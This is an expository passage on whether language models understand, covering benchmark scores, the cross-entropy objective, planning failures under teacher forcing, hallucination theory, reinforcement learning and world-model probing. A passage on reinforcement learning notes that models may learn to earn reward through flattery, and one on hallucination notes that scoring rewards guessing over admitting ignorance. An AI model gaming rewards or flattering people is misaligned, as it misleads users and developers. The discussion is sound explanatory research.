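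People also make mistakes like the models'. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues think the altered surgeon riddle may work similarly, with a familiar question triggering a familiar answer too quickly. They also mention experiments in which people read a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" and later confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. We don't conclude from such mistakes that these people can't read. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, comparing other minds with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform.

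These comparisons weaken the claim that one strange mistake proves a lack of understanding, but they don't show that models' mistakes have the same causes as people's. People tend to correct themselves when someone points out that Noah, not Moses, had the ark, so a fair comparison would look at how a model responds to a hint as well as its first answer.

Appeals to competence could excuse any failure unless defenders name the obstacle in advance and predict that performance will recover when researchers remove it. A defence of failures on the letter puzzles meets this standard if models solve the puzzles once they can run a program. A defender who says a model would have succeeded under ideal conditions must also say what those conditions are.

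The reply also supports some theories of belief more than others. If understanding is an internal state, a hidden competence may be enough. Dennett's theory depends on what we can predict, and many of our predictions about a chatbot would still fail if it had a perfect grasp of family relationships but regularly gave silly answers about surgeons. Dennett could say that the stance works with exceptions, as it does for people. But the more often we have to use the design stance to predict the exceptions, the less the attributed beliefs contribute to our predictions.

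### What the scores of 2026 show

Evidence that models fail at a task also goes out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

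Models improved almost as fast in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of problems meant to be hard even for specialists. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and later solved the last one that no AI had managed. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, then declared it saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. The two percentages aren't quite comparable because of the corrections, but the corrections can't account for most of the difference.

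The robustness strategy is a fair way to judge a particular model, but it can't support a conclusion about language models in general when the evidence is a failure that the next model may not repeat. For example, someone who argued in March that language models couldn't work out unfamiliar rules, because they scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, would have had to withdraw the argument within six months.

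Successes need to be interpreted as carefully as failures. An exam score is evidence that a person understands the material because people who don't understand it usually can't pass, but Mancoridis and colleagues showed that this may not hold for models. This matters less for a new game, because a model has to use the rules to win and can't succeed by reciting a definition it is unable to apply. A lucky shortcut could more easily solve a mathematics problem with a single checkable answer, although it is hard to believe that shortcuts alone would solve nearly every problem in such a collection.

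Neither score shows what happens inside the model, or whether it consciously grasps anything. A score can also depend on the harness the model runs in. Astra scored 62.7% with one of the foundation's harnesses and, on the same day, 99.9% with another, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Someone who thinks of competence as what a system can do in good conditions will prefer the higher figure, but predicting how Astra will behave for Alice requires knowing which of the two harnesses her software resembles.

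High scores make it safer to predict from the intentional stance that a model will succeed. If Alice gives Astra a hard problem and treats the model as a capable agent that wants to solve it, she can expect Astra to succeed, much as she can expect a good chess program to beat her, though she may have no idea which steps it will take. She can't infer from this whether Astra would notice that somebody had changed the surgeon in the riddle. To find out, she would have to give it an altered version that it hadn't seen before.

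## What next-token maximum likelihood training does and does not imply

When a model like Astra does well on a hard test, sceptics often reply that it is only predicting the next token. Enthusiasts argue from the same fact that nothing could predict text so well without understanding it. To judge either argument, we need to know exactly what the training rewards.

### What the training rewards

A language model gives probabilities only for the next token, but these also determine the probability of any whole text. If each word is a token, the probability of "Burundi borders Rwanda" is the probability of starting with "Burundi", times the probability that "borders" comes next, times the probability that "Rwanda" follows those two. For a text of K tokens:

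P(text) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_K | x₁, …, x_K₋₁)

Maximum likelihood training looks for the weights that make the training text as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of small probabilities gives a number too small to work with, so developers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so they reverse the sign and average over the tokens. The result is the cross-entropy loss:

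loss = −(1/K) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_K | x₁, …, x_K₋₁)]

A lower loss means that the model assigned the text a higher probability. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, 0.693 nats if it gave it 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave it 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state an identity that shows what this training aims at. If r is the real distribution of the text and p is the model's distribution, then on average

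loss = H(r) + D(r‖p)

H(r) is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable it would be even to someone who knew all the true frequencies, and training can't change it. D(r‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by reducing this divergence.

Suppose that 90% of texts continue "The country south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi" and 10%, mistakenly, with "Tanzania". A model that matches these shares has a loss of

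−(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.325 nats

Next-token maximum likelihood training rewards a model for matching what people write, including their errors. Suppose 90% of texts complete a sentence about geography with "Burundi", which is correct, and 10% with "Tanzania". A model that gives the two countries those same probabilities has a loss of 0.325 nats, which is the entropy of the text. A model that gives each country 50% has a loss of 0.693, and the extra 0.368 is its divergence from the text. Most people would say that a model that gives Burundi 99% knows more geography than the one that gives it 90%, but its loss is higher, at 0.470, because it gives only 1% to Tanzania, which appears in a tenth of the texts.

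A well-trained model's error rate can vary with context instead of being a tenth for everyone. Suppose half of the texts come from atlases, which always say Burundi, and half from homework, a fifth of which says Tanzania. A model that can distinguish the two should assign Burundi a probability of 100% in an atlas and 80% in homework, which lowers its average loss to 0.250. So the same objective that rewards reproducing mistakes also rewards predicting which texts are likely to contain them. Alice may get a better answer if her question reads like the start of an encyclopedia entry than if it reads like a confused pupil's essay.

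### The argument that good prediction requires understanding

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and starts to announce the criminal's name. Predicting the next word well, which is the name, would require having followed the story. Sutskever thought that the better a model predicts such words, the more it must understand of what the text describes.

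People also put this argument in terms of compression. A predictor can be used to compress text by giving shorter codes to tokens it assigns higher probability. The ideal code for a token with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Recording which country came next in the sentence about Rwanda takes one bit with the 50/50 model and an average of 0.47 bits with the 90/10 model. Facts about the world, such as that rivers flow downhill, can shorten the code further because they affect what people write. Dennett counted a pattern as real if it allowed a shorter description, and a model with a low loss has certainly found patterns of that kind.

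But they needn't be the patterns a careful reader would use. In detective novels the culprit is often a character who seemed harmless and had an alibi. A model could use such conventions to predict the culprit's name more often than chance without using the clues. Its training data might also include a review that gives away the ending. Sutskever's example shows understanding only if the book is new to the model and the clues point to a different character than the conventions do.

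A low average loss is a poor measure of how well a person or model understands text. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites a 2022 study which found that language models predict the next token of web text better than humans do. Humans presumably understood the text at least as well, so much of the models' advantage must come from something else, such as knowing how often a certain kind of website uses a certain phrase, or having stored more facts.

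### What a perfect model of text would reveal

We can make the argument from prediction more exact by asking what someone could learn from a model that matched the text perfectly. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) answer this question for entailment, which is one part of meaning. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not "John has at least three cats".

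They begin with an unrealistic speaker who picks sentences at random from all those he believes. If he has just said that John has at least two cats, he must also believe that John has at least one. He is therefore exactly as likely to say that next as to repeat himself. He is less likely to say that John has at least three, because he believes this in only some of the situations where he believes the first sentence. Writing p(xy) for the probability of x followed by y, Merrill and his co-authors prove that x entails y exactly when

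p(xy) = p(xx)

Nobody talks like this, so they go on to a speaker who tries to be informative and brief, as Paul Grice thought people do. He has no reason to add that John has at least one cat, since his listener knows it already. The only thing that affects how likely he is to say it is how much effort the sentence takes. How seldom he would repeat a sentence pointlessly gives a measure of that effort, which leads to a new test, with $ marking the end of the text:

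p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

If y is redundant after x, the odds that a speaker who has said x adds y rather than stopping are the same as the odds that a speaker who has said y repeats it rather than stopping. Anyone with a perfect model of such speakers' text could check whether these odds are equal and so find out which sentences follow from which, without any experience of the things the sentences describe.

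This answers the claim that text contains no information about meaning, but only under strong assumptions. Speakers must be sincere and never waste words, while actual people lie and repeat themselves for emphasis. The test also recovers only what follows from what, which is the part of meaning that matters in conceptual role theory. Bender and Koller could accept every step and still say that nothing in it connects "cat" with cats. Finally, a person has to apply the test, and a model whose probabilities satisfy the equation might not use the entailment when it answers a question.

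The proof also assumes a perfect model. Merrill and colleagues estimate how much text one would need to check entailment using word counts instead. For pairs of four-word sentences, one would need about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, one would need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as many. Unlike a simple count, a language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues suspected that the models of 2022 estimated the probabilities of rare sentences too poorly to pass the test.

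### Why a trained model can fall short of the best predictor

Sutskever's argument is about the best possible predictor, but training only produces models that fall short of it. One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in ten million depends on knowing Rwanda's neighbours. Going from 50/50 to the right probabilities would save 0.368 nats on that token, which lowers the average loss by about 0.00000004. Learning where newspapers put commas might lower it by more. A model can therefore predict text very well on average and still do very badly on a subject that seldom comes up.

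Training text also covers only some of the situations a user might ask about. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, thinks text full of actions and their consequences may teach a model a good deal about how the world changes, but warns that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions over many steps or when somebody intervenes in an unfamiliar way. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, cite models that predicted the next step of Manhattan taxi routes almost perfectly without learning a coherent map of the streets.

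The most surprising failure occurs when training itself steers the model away from a solution it could easily have learned. Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a puzzle to show this. Five roads leave a town, and each passes through several villages without branching. The model receives a randomly ordered list of which village comes directly after which, along with the name of the last village on one of the roads. It must write the route from the town to that village.

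An easy way to do this is to start at the destination, find the village before it, then the one before that, and so on back to the town, and then write the list in reverse. Working backwards removes the need to choose between the five roads, which a left-to-right reader could do only by looking ahead along all of them.

During training, though, the model predicts each village after seeing all the correct earlier ones, which is the standard method, called teacher forcing. Once it has seen the first village on the right road, it can find each later one by looking up what comes after the village before it. It can fit nearly every token of the answer this way without using the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's unconscious signals.

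Only the first village then requires planning, and the model has lost most of the training signal that could have taught it to plan. To predict that village correctly, the model must trace the whole road backwards. If it gets one step wrong, it will usually get the answer wrong too, so it gets no signal that the other steps were right.

The results fit this account closely. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 puzzles until the models fitted every one. On new puzzles of the same size and shape, the models did no better than choosing a road at random, scoring about 50% with two roads and 20% with five. To test for the cheat directly, the researchers gave a model a randomly chosen first village and let it continue. On most of the maps, the model followed that road to its end almost every time, wherever it led.

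Even small models trained from scratch learned the puzzle when the researchers asked for the route in reverse order. Hiding the earlier parts of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier maps, but on most maps the models then couldn't fit even the training puzzles. So the networks could represent and learn the solution. Two quite different types of network, the transformer and Mamba, failed in the same way under ordinary training, which suggests that the network's design wasn't the cause.

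Bachmann and Nagarajan use the puzzle to separate this problem from a better-known criticism, made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun among others. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. These are errors in carrying out a plan, and a program that checks the output and goes back to correct it might fix them, but it could not recover a plan that the model never learned. The multiplication rule does guarantee that some next-token predictor could match any text, including text by people who plan, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that predictor.

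How much this matters outside the puzzle is uncertain. Bachmann and Nagarajan guess that a model trained on novels might learn to write endings that follow from what came before, but never learn to plan the beginning with the ending in mind. They didn't test this, and their models were small and trained for a single task. Later work suggests that the failure depends on the combination of objective and data. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that ordinary training began to teach planning when the roads kept branching, so that looking up the next village no longer worked. Training a model to predict several tokens at once worked better. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept the training method but changed the text, copying a later piece of the route to an earlier position as a sort of stated goal. Models trained on this text solved longer puzzles.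 *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that ordinary next-token models still struggle on the original puzzle.

There is also evidence that models trained to predict the next token encode information about later ones. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes research that used probes to read the next two or three tokens from the internal activity of GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model. The survey takes this as proof that models plan. The result may show less, since the state that leads a model to write "New" in an address may also make "York" easy to guess. But it does count against the idea that a model trained on one token at a time can contain information about only one token.

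### The argument from training history

Sceptics who say that a model only predicts the next token are explaining its behaviour by where it came from or how it works. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the etiological strategy and find two arguments in it. Suppose Alice says that her chatbot answered "Burundi" because it understands some geography. One sceptic replies that next-token training already explains the answer, so there is no need to appeal to understanding. Another replies that nothing trained that way could understand.

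The argument from superfluity works only if two conditions hold. The first is *competition*: accepting the sceptic's explanation requires giving up Alice's. This condition often fails when we explain what people do. The firing of Bob's neurons explains why he said "Burundi", but so does his knowing the answer, and hardly anyone thinks we have to choose between the two explanations. A sceptic who thinks we do have to choose with chatbots must explain the difference or accept that Bob doesn't know anything either.

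Grzankowski and colleagues think explanations from training usually fail this condition too. Predicting the next token includes many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" means doing a sum, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means drawing a conclusion. A model might fail to learn arithmetic or logic from such examples, but being trained to predict them is hardly evidence that it failed.

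Sometimes the two explanations compete. If Alice learned that her exact question and its answer appeared thousands of times in the training text, she would have less reason to mention geography. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the explanations also compete when a chatbot describes its own feelings. A sceptic therefore has to argue about each ability separately, and can't dismiss them all by describing the training.

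The other condition is that the sceptic's explanation has to be the better one. Sceptics usually argue that theirs is simpler, since it doesn't mention a mind. But simplicity should decide between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues think the sceptic's explanation tells us too little, since it would have explained "Tanzania" just as well as "Burundi". If Alice is right that the chatbot understands the geography, it should also be able to say which country is north of Burundi. A sceptic might answer that the training explanation also predicts something, that the chatbot will fail if she changes the question slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction really comes from the theory that the chatbot matches superficial patterns. Next-token training could produce either a superficial pattern matcher or something better.

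The claim that next-token training rules out understanding is stronger than the claim that it doesn't guarantee understanding, and it needs more support. Grzankowski and colleagues take their example from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which holds that a language model's text can't be based on any model of the reader's state of mind, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They object that a system might learn to represent what people want and believe because this helps it predict what they write. They also point out that nobody has established what kind of history a system needs in order to understand.

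These objections are fair, but they mainly shift the burden of proof. Nobody has shown that chatbots lack a model of the reader, but that isn't evidence that they have one. The case for excluding chatbots is also more persuasive when it includes a reason, as in Bender and Koller's octopus story, where text alone supplies no link between words and things. A sceptic with that reason doesn't need a general principle about histories.

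### Tokens, genes and Play-Doh

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why anyone describing a model in the most basic terms would stop at token prediction, when we could equally say that it only multiplies numbers. One answer is that developers adjusted the multiplication until the model predicted tokens well, so predicting tokens is its purpose. But developers then adjusted its token predictions until it answered questions well, so by the same reasoning its purpose is now to answer questions.

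They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer added colours and moulds, so it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water, but people use it as a lubricant. Since the company has hardly changed the formula for that purpose, they say it is still only a water displacer. On this account, a freshly pretrained model that people happen to use for advice is like WD-40, while a chatbot that developers have trained to give advice is like Play-Doh.

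This is a good reason to stop saying "just", but it doesn't show that the chatbot understands the advice, because a thing's purpose is separate from its mental states. A pocket calculator's purpose is to add numbers, and few people think it understands them.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* also compares the slogan with the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, on which natural selection is really about genes and organisms are only their vehicles. Critics of that view point out that genes affect survival only as parts of an organism, which lives or dies as a whole. The philosopher of biology David Hull distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which interact with their environment and so determine what gets copied. The paper argues that, similarly, a model assembles tokens, but we need to mention sentences, paragraphs and the relations among them to explain why the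 result makes sense.

The comparison works as a point about explanation. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot is good at baseball and bad at baking won't learn much from hearing that it predicts tokens. (A sceptic could add that it predicts tokens from texts about baseball, which is a perfectly good explanation and doesn't mention understanding.)

The paper's account of learning doesn't fit pretraining. It describes a learner that tries out a response and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds, and compares this to a successful type spreading through a population. But in pretraining the model doesn't try out responses. The algorithm raises the probability of the token that actually came next, regardless of what the model would have written. Pretraining also has nothing like the conflict between levels that made biologists look beyond genes, as when a gene spreads by copying itself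 in a way that harms the organism. The losses on the separate tokens add up to exactly the loss on the whole text, so reducing their sum can't make the loss on the whole text worse.

This last point also counts against the sceptic, because it means that "predict the next token" and "make the whole text probable" describe the same objective. A model that gave a good novel a high probability would have to predict both its plot and its words well. The sceptic's description sounds more deflating only because it refers to single tokens rather than whole texts.

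### Traces of the objective

Grzankowski and colleagues complained that the training explanation fits any behaviour and predicts none. That is true of the slogan, but other researchers have used the details of training to predict mistakes that nobody would otherwise have expected. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) take their method from biology. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so we would expect it to have an excellent memory for places, and experiments show that it remembers them better than a related bird that stores less. McCoy and colleagues similarly ask what abilities and weaknesses we should expect in a system that developed by predicting internet text.

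"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that language models would do better when the task, the input and above all the correct answer were probable pieces of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. For example, moving every letter of a message back 12 places in the alphabet is no harder than moving it back 13. But the 13-place shift is over a hundred times more common than the 12-place shift in internet text, where people often use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 perfectly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when it was written in the 13-place cipher, but turned the 12-place version into a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

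| GPT-4's task in 2023 | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely sentence) |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely sentence) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (commonest variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Encode with a 13-place shift | 21% (likely sentence) | 11% (unlikely sentence) |

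GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31 instead. A person who understood either calculation could do both. GPT-4 seems to have been partly working out the answer and partly writing what usually appears in similar text.

This is better evidence than the slogan because McCoy and colleagues predicted where the model would fail. It shows that the details of training, rather than understanding, may explain particular successes. If a model converts temperatures correctly but can't do a similar calculation, we should be slower to credit it with understanding multiplication. But the model also did better than guessing on the improbable versions. It decoded 13% of the unlikely sentences from a cipher, which would be hard to do by writing down likely ones.

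The scores are now out of date. McCoy's team analysed only the effect of next-word prediction, leaving later stages of training for future work, and GPT-4 had to answer without the long written reasoning that newer models produce. In 2024 the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still scored higher when the answer was probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. A current agent can also decode a cipher by writing a three-line program, which works equally well whether or not the message is likely.

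### Why models make things up

The objective may also explain why chatbots state falsehoods confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that we should expect a model that matches its training text well to make some false statements, even if the text contains no errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to judge validity, by checking whether it gave a statement a high enough probability. So if some kind of statement is hard to judge, a model will also produce false statements of that kind. Roughly, its rate of false statements must be at least twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements when used this way.

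For facts that follow a pattern, such as the spelling of common words, the error rate can be very low. People's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't read. Kalai and his colleagues show that the share of such facts appearing exactly once in the training text sets a rough lower limit on the error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many don't appear at all. A model that has learned what birthdays look like will spread its probability over plausible dates, and sampling will pick one of them.

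A model could avoid this by saying that it doesn't know. According to Kalai's team, later training often fails to teach that because most tests score a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same, at zero. A guess then can't do worse than an admission of ignorance, and sometimes wins a point. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses points. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses three, a model that is right with probability p can expect

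p − 3 × (1 − p)

from answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. Otherwise it should admit that it doesn't know.

On Kalai's theory, a chatbot's invention of a nonexistent book is weak evidence about whether it represents the difference between truth and falsehood. Even a model that represented this difference well would invent things about subjects with no pattern to learn, if its training and tests never rewarded it for declining to answer. The theory doesn't show that any model does represent the difference.

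### What reinforcement learning changes

Everything so far concerns training on text that people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response and receives a score. A common version of the objective is to make

average reward − β × D(new model‖old model)

as large as possible. The second term keeps the model from drifting too far from the text it learned from, and β sets how strongly. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

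The earlier model gave Burundi 90% and Tanzania 10%. If "Burundi" now earns a reward of 1, "Tanzania" earns nothing, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of 9 to 1 by e², or about 7.4, which makes them 66.5 to 1. The model then outputs "Burundi" 98.5% of the time. Its loss on the original text rises from 0.325 to 0.435, so it predicts what people write less accurately, though it is a better source on where Burundi is. If confused raters rewarded "Tanzania" instead, the probability of "Burundi" would fall to 55%. The new objective is no more about truth than the old one, unless whatever gives the reward can recognise the truth.

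After reinforcement learning, a model no longer only imitates what people write. It still produces one token at a time, but that describes how it delivers its answers and was never a strong reason to deny that it understands them, since people also speak one word at a time.

Shanahan would resist drawing too sharp a line between training on text and training on human ratings. He imagines an enormous crowd of raters training a model from nothing over geological ages. At first it produces random tokens, then an occasional "the cat" that the raters approve of, and eventually whole sentences, until it is as capable as a model trained on text. If both methods could lead to the same result, a change of method may not matter much. This fits his view that later training only slightly skews the distribution a model has learned.

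That description fits a chatbot that has learned to be polite about politicians. It fits less well when the reward comes from an automatic check of a proof or a program, because a solution can earn the full reward even if no person has written anything like it and no rater would have thought of it. One can still call the result a distribution over tokens, but Bob and any other system that writes text have one too.

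Reinforcement learning also changes the problem of shortcuts. A model that is rewarded only for reaching a village gains nothing by accurately following the wrong road. If it may write out its reasoning first, it can trace the road backwards from the destination before choosing a direction. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that finding the first village in their puzzle depended on this kind of hidden working, which the training data never supplied. However, the model must still find a good method by chance before the reward can reinforce it, and it may learn to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted, for example through flattery.

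Some evidence suggests that training after pretraining connects a model's confidence more closely to the truth. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues followed sixteen models as they worked through problems, and measured how far each step narrowed the range of answers to which the model gave high probability, and whether the right answer became more probable. In models with only pretraining, greater certainty didn't reliably come with a higher probability of the right answer. After fine-tuning on worked solutions or training in reasoning, the two generally went together more closely, although the connection weakened when the problems were too hard for the model. We would expect this because pretraining text includes confident nonsense as well as sound arguments, while worked solutions end in the right answer.

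The argument from exclusion is weaker than it was in 2021, because its premise that training never involved a listener is no longer true of chatbots. The people who read and rate a chatbot's replies during training are listeners in a very limited sense. This doesn't affect Searle's argument, which applies to any program, including one shaped by rewards.

The argument that a chatbot's reports of its own feelings are superfluous becomes, if anything, stronger because developers can reward a model for saying that it enjoys a conversation, or for denying that it enjoys anything, and it will tend to say whichever they rewarded. By contrast, Alice can check its answers about Burundi on a map.

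## Whether trained models contain a model of the world

Researchers look inside trained models for a world model to find out whether next-token training has produced more than a superficial pattern matcher. A world model is an internal structure that tracks the state of what the text is about and how that state changes. It can leave out a lot of detail, and Zhu points out that a mathematical model of the atmosphere captures only what matters for forecasting the weather. If Alice's chatbot has a world model of central Africa, something inside it represents where Rwanda and Burundi are, and its answers about borders, neighbours and routes all depend on that representation.

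### Reading an internal state and changing it

For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers train a probe to predict the correct answers from these activations, then test it on activations from new text. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information, just as a doctor can estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray even though the child doesn't learn her age from her bones.

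The probe may also compute the information it is supposed to find in the model. If a model's activations only list the moves so far in a board game, a complicated enough probe could learn the rules and work out the position from that list. Researchers would then credit the model with a representation of the board that exists only in the probe. To guard against this, they can use a very simple probe. They can also run the same probe on an untrained network to see how well it performs when the network has learned nothing.

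Neither precaution shows that the model uses the information. To find out, researchers have to edit the activations, as in the example of Maxi's chocolate. If changing one piece in the model's representation of the board leads it to predict exactly the moves that the new position allows, it is hard to deny that the model was using that representation.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which used the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of discs that may have flipped several times.

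Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, with no information that there was a board, that C4 was below B4 or that discs had colours. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. A network trained without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the result.

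They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The table shows the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum of activations) | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (a small network of its own) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A probe's accuracy on a trained network needs to be compared with its accuracy on an untrained one. A probe could read about three-quarters of the squares correctly from the untrained Othello network, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

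Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In another thousand cases, no legal game could reach the edited position, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized the right moves for those positions, so it must have computed them from the board it represented.

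The linear probe's poor results left some doubt, because a nonlinear probe can do calculations of its own. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, removed much of that doubt by studying the same network. When a linear probe was trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, it could read the board very accurately. The network represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. This is sensible, since one set of rules then covers both players, but the first team hadn't looked for it.

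The result doesn't depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Without labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models. However, a 2024 analysis, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", argued that the original network works out the board using many overlapping rules of thumb, each covering only some positions.

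### Places, dates and hidden states

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar representations in ordinary language models. They gave Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. The probes put most places they had not been trained on in roughly the right part of the world, and they worked better on larger models. Other probes could estimate when a historical figure had died or when a book or film had come out.

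A language model trained on text can contain something like a rough map of the world. But writers tend to mention nearby places together, so some of the map may be a by-product of which names occur near each other. The study also relied mainly on probing, and it doesn't show that a model uses the map when someone asks for directions.

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues asked what a perfect predictor would have to keep track of. For example, a sign might show a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeat these three steps forever. If you start watching at a random moment, each step is equally likely to come next.

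Suppose you see a 1 and then a 0. The fixed 1 always produces a 1, while the toss does so only half the time, so the first symbol was the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the toss with probability 1/3. Before you see the second symbol, it is therefore the toss with probability 2/3 or the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. The toss would then produce a 0 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the fixed 0 would do so with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, so after you see the 0 they are equally likely. The next symbol is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with a 50% chance of each.

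If you see a 0 and then a 1, similar reasoning shows that the toss must come next. The next symbol again has a 50% chance of being 0, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0. After "1, 0", that later symbol has only a 25% chance of being 0. Someone who remembered only the odds for the next symbol would miss this difference.

Your probabilities for the three steps are called a belief state. Once you have them, no other detail of what you saw will help you predict the rest. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of hidden processes like this one, though with more randomness. With three hidden states, every belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and in one process the possible points form a fractal. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the transformer's activations. In another process, some belief states gave the same odds for the next token but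 different odds for later ones, and the activations still distinguished them.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* notes that next-token training doesn't strictly require a transformer to keep an up-to-date summary at every step, because it can look back at earlier tokens whenever it needs them. The networks kept such a summary on these small processes, but that doesn't guarantee that they will on harder ones.

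### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

A model can choose valid moves almost perfectly without representing the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and seven columns and ends only when the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

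Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should find a continuation that is possible after one but not the other. The Connect 4 program fails completely because it never distinguishes two boards.

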